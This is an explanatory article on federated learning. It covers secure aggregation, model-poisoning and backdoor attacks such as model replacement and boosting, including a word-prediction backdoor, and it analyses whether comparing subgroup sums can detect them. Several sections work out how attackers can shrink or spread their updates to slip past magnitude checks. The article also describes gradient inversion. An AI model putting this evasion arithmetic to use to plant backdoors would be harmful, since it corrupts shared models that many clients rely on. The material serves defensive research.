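# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by comparing the magnitudes of subgroup aggregates

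## How does federated learning work, and why does the server see only sums?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks (the clients) each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the resulting changes. A central server averages the changes, applies them to the shared model and sends it out again for another round. The method suits data that owners are not allowed to pool or do not want to, such as typed messages and patient files. However, the server cannot watch clients train, so a dishonest client can try to sabotage the model by sending back any changes it chooses. Many systems also encrypt the changes so that the server can read only their sum, which protects honest clients' privacy but makes it harder to tell who is dishonest. One proposed remedy is to sort the clients at random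 into subgroups, add up each subgroup's changes separately, and look for totals that are suspiciously large.

### One round of training

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, in which each round has three phases. In the selection phase, phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network connect to the server, possibly tens of thousands at a time, and the server picks a few hundred. In the configuration phase, the server sends each of them the current model and instructions for training. In the reporting phase, the phones return their results, and the server averages those that arrive in time and ignores the rest. Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out, so the server typically selects 130% of the number it needs. A next-word predictor for Google's keyboard, with about 1.4 million parameters,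 took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each.

For the arithmetic, a model is just a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write X(t) for the list at the start of round t, N for the number of clients taking part, and x_u for the list that client u holds after training on its own data. The server then computes

X(t+1) = X(t) + (η/N) Σ (x_u − X(t))

where the sum Σ runs over all N clients and η, the server learning rate, controls how far the server moves the model. At η = 1 the new model is the plain average of the clients' models. The difference x_u − X(t) is client u's *update*. Notation varies between papers: in the version that Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, use, the divisor is the whole population of n clients although only m of them take part, so a plain average there requires η = n/m.

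Suppose the model has two parameters, X(t) = (10, 20), and three clients take part. After local training, client A holds (13, 24), client B holds (11, 20) and client C holds (9, 22). Their updates are (3, 4), (1, 0) and (−1, 2), which sum to (3, 6) and average to (1, 2). With η = 1 the new model is (11, 22); with η = 0.5 it is (10.5, 21).

The *magnitude* of an update, also called its norm, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Client A's update has magnitude √(9 + 16) = 5, client B's has magnitude 1 and client C's about 2.2. The same formula applies to an update with millions of entries. Magnitude measures how far an update pulls the model, but not in which direction.

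Some systems give more weight to clients with more data. The server then needs the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights, but it still doesn't need to see any one client's contribution.

### Poisoned updates and backdoors

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning attacks broadly, as attacks on a machine-learning system during training. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with training examples or their labels, then lets training run as usual. In *model poisoning*, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters, which in federated learning means sending a manipulated update. This gives the attacker much more influence than data poisoning does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that whoever controls a client controls its data, its training settings and the update it submits. The averaging rule doesn't limit the size of an update, so an attacker can multiply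 its own by a scale factor to keep the honest updates from diluting it.

Some attackers just want to ruin the model. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and it is usually easy to notice because overall accuracy drops. A *backdoor* makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on chosen inputs and behave normally on all others, so it is harder to notice. The running example of Bagdasaryan and colleagues is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but still recognises other cars and actual birds. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only 30 of them show green cars, so the backdoor would hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

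This backdoor is *semantic*, because its trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, in this case a green car. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, whereas earlier image backdoors required the attacker to insert a small patch of pixels into each picture.

### What a single update can give away

An update contains traces of the data used to compute it, so a server that examined every update before averaging, as an obvious precaution, could learn about clients' data. For example, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) warn in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that a user's latest update to a language model can sometimes reveal individual words that the user typed. A word predictor stores a separate block of parameters for each word in its vocabulary. In the model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained, a client changed only the blocks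 for words in its own data, so anyone who saw which blocks had changed could list those words.

Images can leak too, through *gradient inversion*, the reconstruction of training data from the changes they cause. Consider a network whose first layer multiplies the whole input by a set of weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes on only positive results. If a single training example x activates one unit of that layer, the gradient is c·x for the unit's weights and c for its bias, where c is a number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly. With larger batches, several examples usually activate each unit, so the division gives a mixture of them, which limited earlier attacks of this type.

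In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover individual examples from a gradient that mixes several. They subtract each recovered example from the gradient, which often leaves another unit with only one example, and repeat. A server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The method needs that particular kind of first layer and works on the gradient of a single training step, whereas clients in many systems take several steps before they report.

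Researchers disagree somewhat about how worrying this is for deployed systems. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied the more common approach, in which the attacker starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until it produces the observed update. They judge reconstruction improbable for modern, performance-optimised image models, even when a client trains on one image at a time. But they excluded closed-form attacks like the one above and attacks that use a learned model of what the data look like. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that such learned models improve reconstruction and that inversion now extends to large batches and text. These findings are compatible because leakage depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the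 attacker's prior knowledge, and a client can rarely check all three.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose sensitive information to the other participant, and the project was not extended.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

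*Secure aggregation* is possible because the server needs only totals. In the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

This example uses the first entries of the three updates above, which are 3, 1 and −1. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 is followed by 0. Clients A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 67, and B and C on 26.

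| Client | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +67 | 110 → 10 |
| B | 1 | −40, +26 | −13 → 87 |
| C | −1 | −67, −26 | −94 → 6 |

The server adds 10 + 87 + 6 = 103, which wraps around to 3, the correct total. Dividing by three gives 1, the first entry of the average update. The server can't learn anything about client B from the 87 alone, because every possible true value fits it equally well under some choice of masks.

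A real update needs a mask for each of its entries. To avoid exchanging such long lists, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed through a standard key exchange, and both expand it into the same list of pseudorandom numbers. Before masking, clients convert fractional updates into whole numbers. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without this protection.

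If a client drops out, the masks that its partners added to their updates no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each client splits the secret key used to derive its masks into shares and gives them to the other clients. If enough clients remain, the server can use their shares to rebuild the missing client's key and remove the leftover masks. Each client also adds a second mask of its own, which keeps its update hidden if it arrives after the others have sent the server their shares of that key.

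Secure aggregation is older than federated learning. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey, Mansouri, Önen and colleagues trace the term to work on wireless sensor networks around 2003, and count 37 cryptographic schemes for federated learning alone. Not all of them use masks. In the recent protocol *DisAgg*, clients split their updates among a small committee of other clients, who add up the pieces they receive and send only the sums to the server. With either approach, the server gets the total but cannot separate it into individual updates.

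### What the server can no longer check

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns nothing about honest clients' updates beyond their sum, but it doesn't ensure that clients are honest. A client can mask a poisoned update the same way as a genuine one, and the masks will still cancel in the sum.

Most of the defences that researchers had developed for distributed training need the clients' separate updates, so they do not work when the server sees only the sum. Some compare the updates by magnitude or angle and discard those that disagree with the rest. Others replace the average with a median, which a few extreme values cannot shift far. In the example, the values 3, 1 and −1 have the total 3 and the median 1, but the values 43, −20 and −20 also have the total 3, and their median is −20. No calculation on the total can distinguish the two cases. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key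 Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still treats it as unclear whether such robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation, while noting that a single malicious client can manipulate a plain sum. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes secure aggregation over clusters of clients, starts from the same difficulty.

The server can still measure the magnitude of the total. An unusually large total might suggest poisoning, but the server could compare it only with totals from earlier rounds. It also could not tell which client was responsible, so it could only discard the whole round, including the honest updates. Testing the finished model is not much better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, observe that the server may have no suitable validation data, and a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

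Google's 2019 system instead used Android's remote attestation to check that each participating phone and its software were genuine. Its designers claimed only "some protection" against poisoning, and they did not address people who use genuine, uncompromised phones to steer a model.

### Subgroups as a middle course

The N clients can be divided into G subgroups of n clients each, so that N = Gn, with secure aggregation run separately inside each subgroup. The server then receives G sums. It would see every update if n = 1, and only the grand total if n = N. With 1,000 clients in 25 subgroups of 40, the server can compare 25 totals, while each client's update stays mixed with 39 others. The final model does not change, because adding the 25 subgroup totals gives the same result as adding all 1,000 updates at once.

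Google's production design already aggregated updates in subgroups, though for a different reason. Bonawitz and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper that several of secure aggregation's resource demands, above all the server's computation, grow with the square of the number of participants, which in practice limits one run of the protocol to hundreds of users. With pairwise masking, for example, splitting 1,000 clients into 25 subgroups of 40 reduces the number of pairs from 499,500 to 19,500. The engineers therefore ran a separate instance of the protocol on each of several server processes, called Aggregators. Each training task set a minimum group size, k. A Master Aggregator then combined the intermediate sums into the final total "without Secure Aggregation".

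When secure aggregation was on, Google's servers therefore held the sums of groups of at least k phones in readable form, although only in working memory, because the system stored nothing about a round until the final total was complete. To that extent, a working system in 2019 already made the privacy concession that subgroup comparison requires. The engineers presented the grouping as a way to handle more phones, not as a way to find attackers. *SAFELearning* used it to find attackers. Its subgroups are random, clients cannot identify them before submitting, and the server sees only part of each subgroup's total.

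## Why must an attacker enlarge its update?

Averaging dilutes every update. With 1,000 clients and η = 1, a client that sends an update of magnitude 1 moves the global model by only 0.001. This matters little to honest clients, because many of their updates point in similar directions while the model still has common patterns to learn. An attacker wants a change that no other client's update contributes to, so its own update must be large enough to produce the whole change after averaging.

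### Deriving the scale factor

Suppose that *a* of the N clients in a round are attackers who want to move the global model from X(t) to X(t) + δ. The *target shift* δ is a list of numbers as long as the model. Let H be the sum of the honest updates and A the sum of the attackers' updates. The averaging rule then requires

δ = (η/N)(H + A), and therefore A = (N/η)δ − H

If the attackers share the work equally, each of them sends

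A/a = (N/(ηa))δ − H/a ≈ γδ, where γ = N/(ηa)

The number γ is the *scale factor*. The approximation is good when H is small compared with (N/η)δ. This is most plausible close to convergence, when the model has nearly stopped improving. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that honest updates at that stage mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they largely cancel. In their experiments, different clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another.

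Suppose 999 honest updates each have magnitude 2. If they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has magnitude 2 × √999 ≈ 63, and averaging moves the model by only 0.06. If they all point the same way, the sum has magnitude 1,998 and the model moves by 2. Updates early in training are closer to the second case.

The table below gives the factors for N = 1,000 and η = 1. Its last column assumes a target shift of magnitude 0.5 and ignores H.

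| Attackers in the round | Scale factor γ | Magnitude of each attacker's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 27 | about 37 | about 18.5 |

In every row, the attackers' updates must add up to 1,000 times δ, so adding attackers only reduces how much each one must contribute. The server can make the attack harder by lowering its learning rate. At η = 0.1, every factor in the table is ten times as large, but honest updates also move the model only a tenth as far, so training slows down.

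### Model replacement in one round

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an attack they named *model replacement*, in which one attacker enlarges its update by the full factor. The attacker trains a copy of the current model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, then enlarges the update so that averaging replaces the global model with the attacker's copy.

They used two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Besides the green-car backdoor, they tested backdoors for cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients and selected 100 per round. The backdoor in this task made the model complete a particular sentence with the attacker's chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

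The scale factor was about 100 in both tasks, although each round had 10 clients in the image task and 100 in the word task. In the image task, the server moved the model only a tenth of the way to the clients' average, so the factor was 10/0.1 = 100. In the word task, the server moved the model almost the whole way to the average, so the factor was close to the number of clients.

A single attacker that enlarged its update raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% in one round, without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued, though even a fairly weak word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. An attacker that trained on the same kind of backdoor data but did not enlarge its update could not introduce the backdoor at all in one round.

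Unscaled attacks could work if the attacker controlled many more clients and kept trying. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data. In the word task, model replacement needed about 0.01% of the clients, or eight clients, to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper gives two figures for unscaled poisoning, 400 clients in its introduction and 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) in its results.

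The image experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature, so no honest client trained the model to label such images correctly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say the attack also works without this advantage, but the model forgets the backdoor faster. They also measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, which is a narrow test of whether the model had learned to misclassify green cars in general.

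### Partial scaling and timing

The attack could succeed with less than the full factor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the factor in the word task, keeping N/η at 100, backdoor accuracy reached 100% at the full factor but was already high at smaller ones. The formula gives the factor that replaces the entire model, but the attacker only needs to change the model's answer on a few inputs. Moving the model partway towards the attacker's can be enough for that.

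Timing affected how long a backdoor lasted more than whether the attacker could insert it. In a 10,000-round training run, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, because the honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. An attacker can't choose when the server selects it, but many systems keep training a model after it has converged, which gives the attacker more chances.

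Later work suggests that experimental settings account for some of this persistence. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) re-examined A3FL, a newer attack that adapts its trigger to the model. In the original experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began, which weakened the updates that would otherwise have overwritten the backdoor. Holding that rate constant reduced backdoor accuracy after the attack by about 42% and the time it stayed above 50% by up to 79%, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%.

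### Boosting in every round

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied an attacker who takes part from the start of training. They divided Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, among ten clients so that each had similar data. One malicious client tried to make the model classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. In each round, it computed an update towards that goal and multiplied it by ten, the number of clients. The researchers called this *explicit boosting*.

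The global model assigned the wrong label to the sandal with a confidence of 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4. It still learned to classify other pictures well. Without boosting, the attack failed completely, even when the malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its training data.

Bhagoji and colleagues boosted only the part of the update that served the malicious goal, and they said that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method of replacing the whole model was ineffective before convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that their attack works in any round, and that boosting makes the model forget so quickly that the attacker has to take part in every round. Their own timing results partly support the first criticism, since early backdoors did not last.

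Bhagoji and colleagues also tried two aggregation rules other than averaging. When the server took the median of each parameter, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 14 rounds without boosting. When it used Krum, which selects the one update closest to its neighbours, a boosting factor of 2 was enough. So the attacker needs a large factor because the server averages the updates.

In the experiment, even after tenfold boosting, the values in the malicious update spanned a narrower range than those in an honest update, and more of them were close to zero. This complicates any defence that relies on magnitude. Changing the label of one picture takes only a small shift in the model, which may still be small when multiplied by ten. The scale factor sets the size of the attacker's update relative to the shift the attacker wants, not relative to the updates of honest clients. Bhagoji and colleagues could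 still detect this attack by measuring the malicious update's distance from the other updates, but that check requires the server to see updates separately.

### Three ways to send a smaller update

An attacker who wants to be less conspicuous can recruit more attackers, which lowers γ; aim for a smaller shift, which lowers the magnitude of γδ without changing γ; or spread the attack over many rounds, which reduces the shift needed in any one round.

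An attacker who controls ten times as many clients can make each update a tenth as large, but must compromise real devices or register fake ones to do so. Zhang and colleagues exclude fake clients by assuming that a trusted party authenticates every client. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people and found that backdoor attacks became less successful when the attacker controlled under 1% of the clients. They note that a realistic mobile system might have ten million clients or more, and 1% of ten million is 100,000 devices.

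The attackers also have to coordinate without knowing exactly how many of them the server will select. If they prepare for 27 and the server picks 20, their combined update is about 26% smaller than intended. If five attackers each apply the scaling factor meant for one, their combined update is five times as large as intended.

When there are enough attackers, they do not need to enlarge their updates. *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) used a standard set-up in which half of each round's clients were malicious. With plain averaging, the formula gives a factor of only 2 here. Scaling the malicious models by 5 and by 10 made the attack succeed only slightly more often and reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

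An attacker can aim for a smaller shift in the global model by penalising its own model's distance from the current global model during training. This weakens the backdoor or narrows the choice of backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a low learning rate to find a backdoored image model close to the current one, and backdoor accuracy dropped soon after the attack, then recovered. They explain that most models very close to such a model do not contain the backdoor, so honest updates easily move the global model to one without it.

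The size of the update depends considerably on the backdoor. At a fixed factor of 80, the update had magnitude 26.7 for "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" and 89.5 for "pasta from Astoria is palatable". Dividing by 80 gives target shifts of about 0.33 and 1.1. Common target words and rare trigger phrases needed smaller shifts, and inserting several backdoors at once needed larger ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shift can't become arbitrarily small as long as the attacker's goal differs from the main task. This is reasonable, but it does not establish how small the shift can be.

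An attacker who spreads the shift over ten rounds needs, in principle, to move the model only a tenth as far in each, but must be selected repeatedly. If a server picks 1,000 clients per round from ten million, each client takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, and Google's keyboard model needed only 3,000 rounds in total. The attacker would therefore have to control thousands of devices to have at least one selected in most rounds. A hospital in a ten-member consortium, by contrast, can take part in every round.

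The attacker must also overcome resistance from honest clients. Once the global model has moved towards the backdoor, it fits honest clients' data less well, so their ordinary training produces larger updates that pull the model back. These updates tend to point in similar directions, so H no longer cancels. In the formula for A, the attackers must add enough to offset H as well as to produce the new shift.

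Zhang and colleagues tested whether this resistance sets a minimum scale factor. In experiments they call preliminary, repeated attacks still needed a minimum factor proportional to 1/η. They conclude that the server, which controls η and need not reveal it, can make it hard for attackers to choose a suitable factor.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one plot, and the passage presenting it does not specify the dataset, the number of attackers or the backdoor accuracy that counted as success. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formula also predicts the dependence on 1/η, so the plot supports the formula. It does not show that every repeated attack needs a conspicuous update, because other attack methods may have a lower minimum. Zhang and colleagues also describe continuous attacks as a challenging problem even when the server can see every update.

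### How much the arithmetic proves

For full replacement in a single round, the need for a large push is a mathematical fact. Whatever training method the attackers use, at least one of them must send an update of magnitude no less than

((N/η)‖δ‖ − ‖H‖)/a

where the double bars denote magnitude. Take N = 1,000, η = 1, a target shift of magnitude 0.5 and an honest sum of magnitude 63, as above. One attacker must then send an update of magnitude at least 437. With 27 attackers, the largest update must have magnitude at least 16. Honest updates are often far smaller: in the handwriting experiment of Sun and colleagues, 90% of them were below 2 in most rounds.

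But the bound depends on the size of the shift. If H is negligible and honest updates have magnitude 2, then 27 attackers can produce a shift of magnitude 0.054 without any of them sending an update larger than an honest one. Whether a shift that small is useful depends on the model and the backdoor, and can only be determined by experiment. The bound also does not cover an attacker who accepts partial replacement or can return in later rounds.

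Zhang and colleagues base *SAFELearning* on the claim that attackers must amplify their updates dramatically in both one-round and continuous attacks. The arithmetic establishes this for one-round replacement when the attackers are few and the target shift is not tiny. For continuous attacks, the claim rests mainly on their preliminary experiment.

Researchers now often test attacks with little or no enlargement. The "scaling attack" in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) multiplies malicious updates by only 2, which at η = 1 would replace the model fully only if half the clients were malicious. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues still include model replacement for single-round attacks, but their main tests give an attacker with 10% of the clients 300 rounds to act, a setting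 they consider more practical.

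## What does a subgroup's average reveal about the attackers in it?

To replace the global model in one round, attackers must send updates that add up to about (N/η)δ. Dividing the clients into subgroups splits this total without changing it, because each subgroup's average contains only the contributions of the attackers in that subgroup. The server cannot count the attackers in a subgroup and can only look for averages that differ from the others by more than honest variation would explain. Its chances of detecting the attack therefore depend on how unevenly the attackers are distributed across subgroups and how much honest averages vary.

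### How far attackers shift an average

Suppose that *a* attackers share the work equally, so that each sends γδ with γ = N/(ηa). If subgroup i contains k_i of them, they add k_i·γδ to its sum. Dividing by n, and using N = Gn, gives the shift in the subgroup's average:

k_i · γδ/n = k_i · Gδ/(ηa)

The numbers k_i add up to *a*, so a subgroup contains a/G attackers on average, and the mean shift over all subgroups is δ/η. This mean shift does not depend on *a*, because it is the shift needed to move the global model by δ.

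The server can compare subgroups only with one another, so what matters is how much the shifts differ. When the assignment is random, the standard deviation of k_i is about √(a(G−1))/G. Multiplying by G‖δ‖/(ηa) gives the spread of the shifts:

spread ≈ (‖δ‖/η) · √((G−1)/a)

When a = 1, one subgroup shifts by Gδ/η and the other G − 1 do not shift. The mean shift is δ/η and the mean squared shift is G‖δ‖²/η², so the variance is (G−1)‖δ‖²/η², which agrees with the formula. With more attackers, the formula is slightly too high because subgroups have a fixed size, and each attacker in a subgroup leaves fewer places there for the others. Multiplying by √((N−a)/(N−1)) makes the formula exact.

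The table uses N = 999, G = 27 and n = 37. This is close to the set-up that Zhang and colleagues tested (1,000 clients in 27 subgroups), but it makes the subgroups equal in size. As before, η = 1 and the target shift has magnitude 0.5.

| Attackers | Shift per attacker in a subgroup's average | Mean shift | Spread of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 27 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
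| 100 | 0.135 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Quadrupling the number of attackers roughly halves the spread. Larger numbers help attackers because each can send a smaller update and chance distributes them more evenly across subgroups.

### How much honest averages vary

Honest subgroup averages differ too, though less than single updates do. Aramoon, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Federated Learning*, propose running secure aggregation in several groups of clients and applying existing defences to the group averages. To explain why this should help, they borrow a standard result about samples drawn without replacement. If the updates of P clients have variance σ_j² in parameter j, the average of n randomly chosen updates has variance

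(σ_j²/n) · (P−n)/(P−1)

The first factor reflects averaging n updates, which divides the variance by n and the standard deviation by √n. The second factor corrects for the finite population. It equals 1 when n = 1 and falls to 0 when n = P, because the only possible subgroup is then the whole population. When subgroups divide up the clients of one round, P equals N. For n = 37 and P = N = 999, the correction lowers the standard deviation by less than 2%.

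In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) found experimentally that the magnitude of the averaged update fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of clients.

Let σ² be the sum of σ_j² over all parameters, so that σ is the typical distance between an honest update and the honest mean. Substituting N = Gn into the formula, the typical distance between an honest subgroup average and the honest mean is

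σ · √((G−1)/(N−1))

The factor √(G−1) also appears in the spread caused by attackers. Dividing the corrected spread by this distance gives

(‖δ‖/(ησ)) · √((N−a)/a)

and G has dropped out. (The calculation ignores the few places in which attackers replace honest clients.) By this measure, smaller subgroups do not help the server at all, because they raise the signal and the noise by the same factor. The next table shows this for 27 attackers, with honest updates of magnitude 2 that have almost no common direction, so that σ ≈ 2.

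| Subgroups | Typical honest distance | Shift from one attacker | Spread of shifts | Expected clean subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 111 clients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.4 (4%) |
| 27 of 37 clients | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 9.6 (36%) |
| 111 of 9 clients | 0.66 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 86.7 (78%) |

The spread is 1.5 times the honest distance in every row, but the disturbance is distributed differently. With nine subgroups of 111 clients, nearly all contain attackers and they differ only in how many. With 111 subgroups of nine clients, most are clean and a minority carry the whole attack. Each of that minority stands out much further, because one attacker shifts the subgroup's average by about three times the honest distance, compared with 0.9 times in a subgroup of 111. The standard deviation over all subgroups does not distinguish a few large shifts from many moderate ones, but the difference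 matters if the server is to discard the bad subgroups and keep the good ones. The drawback of smaller subgroups is that each client is hidden among eight others instead of 110.

### How many subgroups stay clean

A subgroup is *clean* if it contains no attackers. The chance of this is

(N−n)/N × (N−n−1)/(N−1) × …

with one factor for each attacker, or roughly (1 − 1/G)^a. For 27 subgroups of 37, multiplying the exact chance by 27 gives these expected numbers:

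- 5 attackers: 22.3 clean subgroups
- 27 attackers: 9.6
- 100 attackers: 0.5

Five attackers have a 68% chance of landing in five different subgroups. Even if they do, most of the subgroup averages are honest, and the server can judge the rest against them. If the server discarded exactly the subgroups with attackers, it would lose about 17% of the honest updates. With 27 attackers it would lose 63%, and with 100 it would usually lose all or nearly all of them.

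A comparison can go wrong well before every subgroup contains an attacker. Many statistical rules treat the middle of the distribution as normal, which requires most subgroups to be clean. Here, most subgroups are clean, on average, only with up to 18 attackers, or 1.8% of the clients. With 27 attackers, the typical subgroup contains one attacker.

If every attacker sends the same update, the subgroup averages shift equally only when each subgroup contains the same number of attackers. Zhang and colleagues argue that random assignment makes this extremely unlikely, and they are right about the probability. For 27 attackers assigned independently to 27 subgroups, the chance of exactly one attacker in each subgroup is 27!/27²⁷, or about 2.5 in 100 billion. Accounting for the fixed subgroup size raises it to 3.5 in 100 billion.

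However, this number makes the defence look stronger than it is, because attackers only need a distribution whose unevenness is small compared with honest variation. A typical outcome for 27 attackers is about ten subgroups with none, ten with one, five with two and two with three or more. The averages then shift by 0, 0.5, 1 and at least 1.5 respectively. These differences are easy to see when honest updates have magnitude 2, because clean averages then have magnitudes near 0.33. They are harder to see if honest updates are five times as large. The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot find out who shares their subgroup and adjust their updates to match.

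### What changes when there are millions of parameters

The test so far compares the size of the shift with the typical distance between honest averages. That would be reasonable if an update were a single number, but an update is a list of perhaps millions of numbers, and Euclidean distances behave differently in that many dimensions.

Two independently chosen directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and later Charles and colleagues, found this in real client updates. When perpendicular vectors are added, their magnitudes combine by Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose honest updates have magnitude 10 and no common direction. The average of 37 honest updates then has magnitude 10/√37 ≈ 1.64. If an attacker shifts this average by 0.5 in a perpendicular direction, the magnitude rises by only 4.5%, to √(1.64² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.72,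 rather than to 2.14, the sum of the two magnitudes.

The server may still be able to detect such a small increase, because the magnitudes of clean averages may vary even less. If all honest updates had exactly the same magnitude and independent random directions in d dimensions, the magnitudes of their subgroup averages would vary by a fraction of only about 1/√(2d). For a million parameters that is 0.07%, so an increase of 4.5% would be conspicuous.

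Honest clients' updates vary in magnitude. If their squared magnitudes have a standard deviation as large as their mean, the magnitudes of subgroup averages vary by about 8%, which hides the attacker's 4.5% effect. Groups of clients with similar data add further variation, because their updates partly share a direction and do not cancel. The noise that matters in practice is therefore how much the length of the honest deviation differs between subgroups, not the length itself. This difference depends on the clients' data and cannot be calculated from N and n alone.

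Measuring magnitudes from zero makes the attackers' shift harder to detect early in training, when honest updates still have a large common part. If that part has magnitude 2 and individual deviations contribute 0.33 at right angles to it, a clean average has magnitude 2.03, and a shift of 0.5 at right angles to both raises it only to 2.09. The server could remove the common part by measuring distances from the mean of all subgroups, but the attackers have moved that mean by δ/η. With 27 attackers in 27 subgroups, a subgroup with one attacker would appear not to have shifted, while every clean subgroup would appear to have shifted by 0.5 in the opposite direction.

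### Honest clients that look like attackers

Aramoon and colleagues attribute the variation among honest clients' updates to differences in the clients' data and randomness in the training algorithm. The randomness affects all clients alike, but the differences in data affect some clients more than others, round after round, which causes the false alarms.

The server cannot tell from the average whether a subgroup contains one very large update or several moderately large ones, or whether a large update is honest or poisoned. In the example with 27 attackers, each sends an update of magnitude 18.5, which shifts its subgroup's average by 0.5. An honest update of that magnitude would shift the average by the same amount. With 100 attackers, each needs a magnitude of only 5, which is 2.5 times an honest update of magnitude 2.

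*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) measured the relative size of honest updates in a simulated network of ten oilfield sites that jointly train a model to recognise cyberattacks. Attacks made up between 14% and 95% of the traffic, depending on the site. The servers computed a reference update on a small trusted dataset and judged each site's update against its magnitude. Over the first six rounds of one run without attackers, the median honest update was 1.22 times as large as the reference, the 99th percentile was 1.93 and the maximum was 2.07.

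This range is fairly narrow, but when the servers rejected every update more than 1.5 times as large as the reference, they still rejected 43.5% of honest updates. They accepted 82.4% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical data, but only 33.7% from the third with the least typical data. With a limit of 2.5, they still rejected 9.2% of honest updates. Every ratio in the first six rounds was below 2.5, so the range must have been wider later in training or under other divisions of the data. With a limit of 3.5, rejections fell below 1% and the bias against unusual sites disappeared, but a backdoor update enlarged threefold also got through, and the backdoor then worked 87% of the time.

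These tests examined single sites, and a subgroup average would smooth out some of the differences. But if an unusual client makes its subgroup look suspicious, the server discards the 36 other updates as well. Because the server assigns subgroups randomly each round, the same client could affect a different set of clients in the next one.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) recorded update magnitudes for 100 clients with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images. One client was training a backdoor, and its updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, so this attack evidently did not rely on enlarging them. The honest clients with the largest and most variable updates were most often mistaken for attackers, so magnitude was misleading in this experiment. Zawad and colleagues (2021) had already warned that when data are uneven, an honest client can overfit to its own examples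 and come to resemble a compromised one, which gives real attackers a way to disguise themselves.

Unequal amounts of data make matters worse in two ways. Many systems have each client go through its dataset once per round, so a client with six times as much data takes six times as many training steps and can move up to six times as far. If the system also weights updates by dataset size, the client counts for six times as much in the average. (The oilfield sites all took 30 steps per round regardless of their size, which probably helped to keep their magnitudes close together.)

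Weighting also reduces the benefit of averaging. For weights w, the effective number of clients in a subgroup is (Σw)²/Σw². If one client in a subgroup of 37 holds as much data as the other 36 combined, the effective number is only 3.9, and variation among honest clients' updates shifts the subgroup's average about three times as much as with equal weights.

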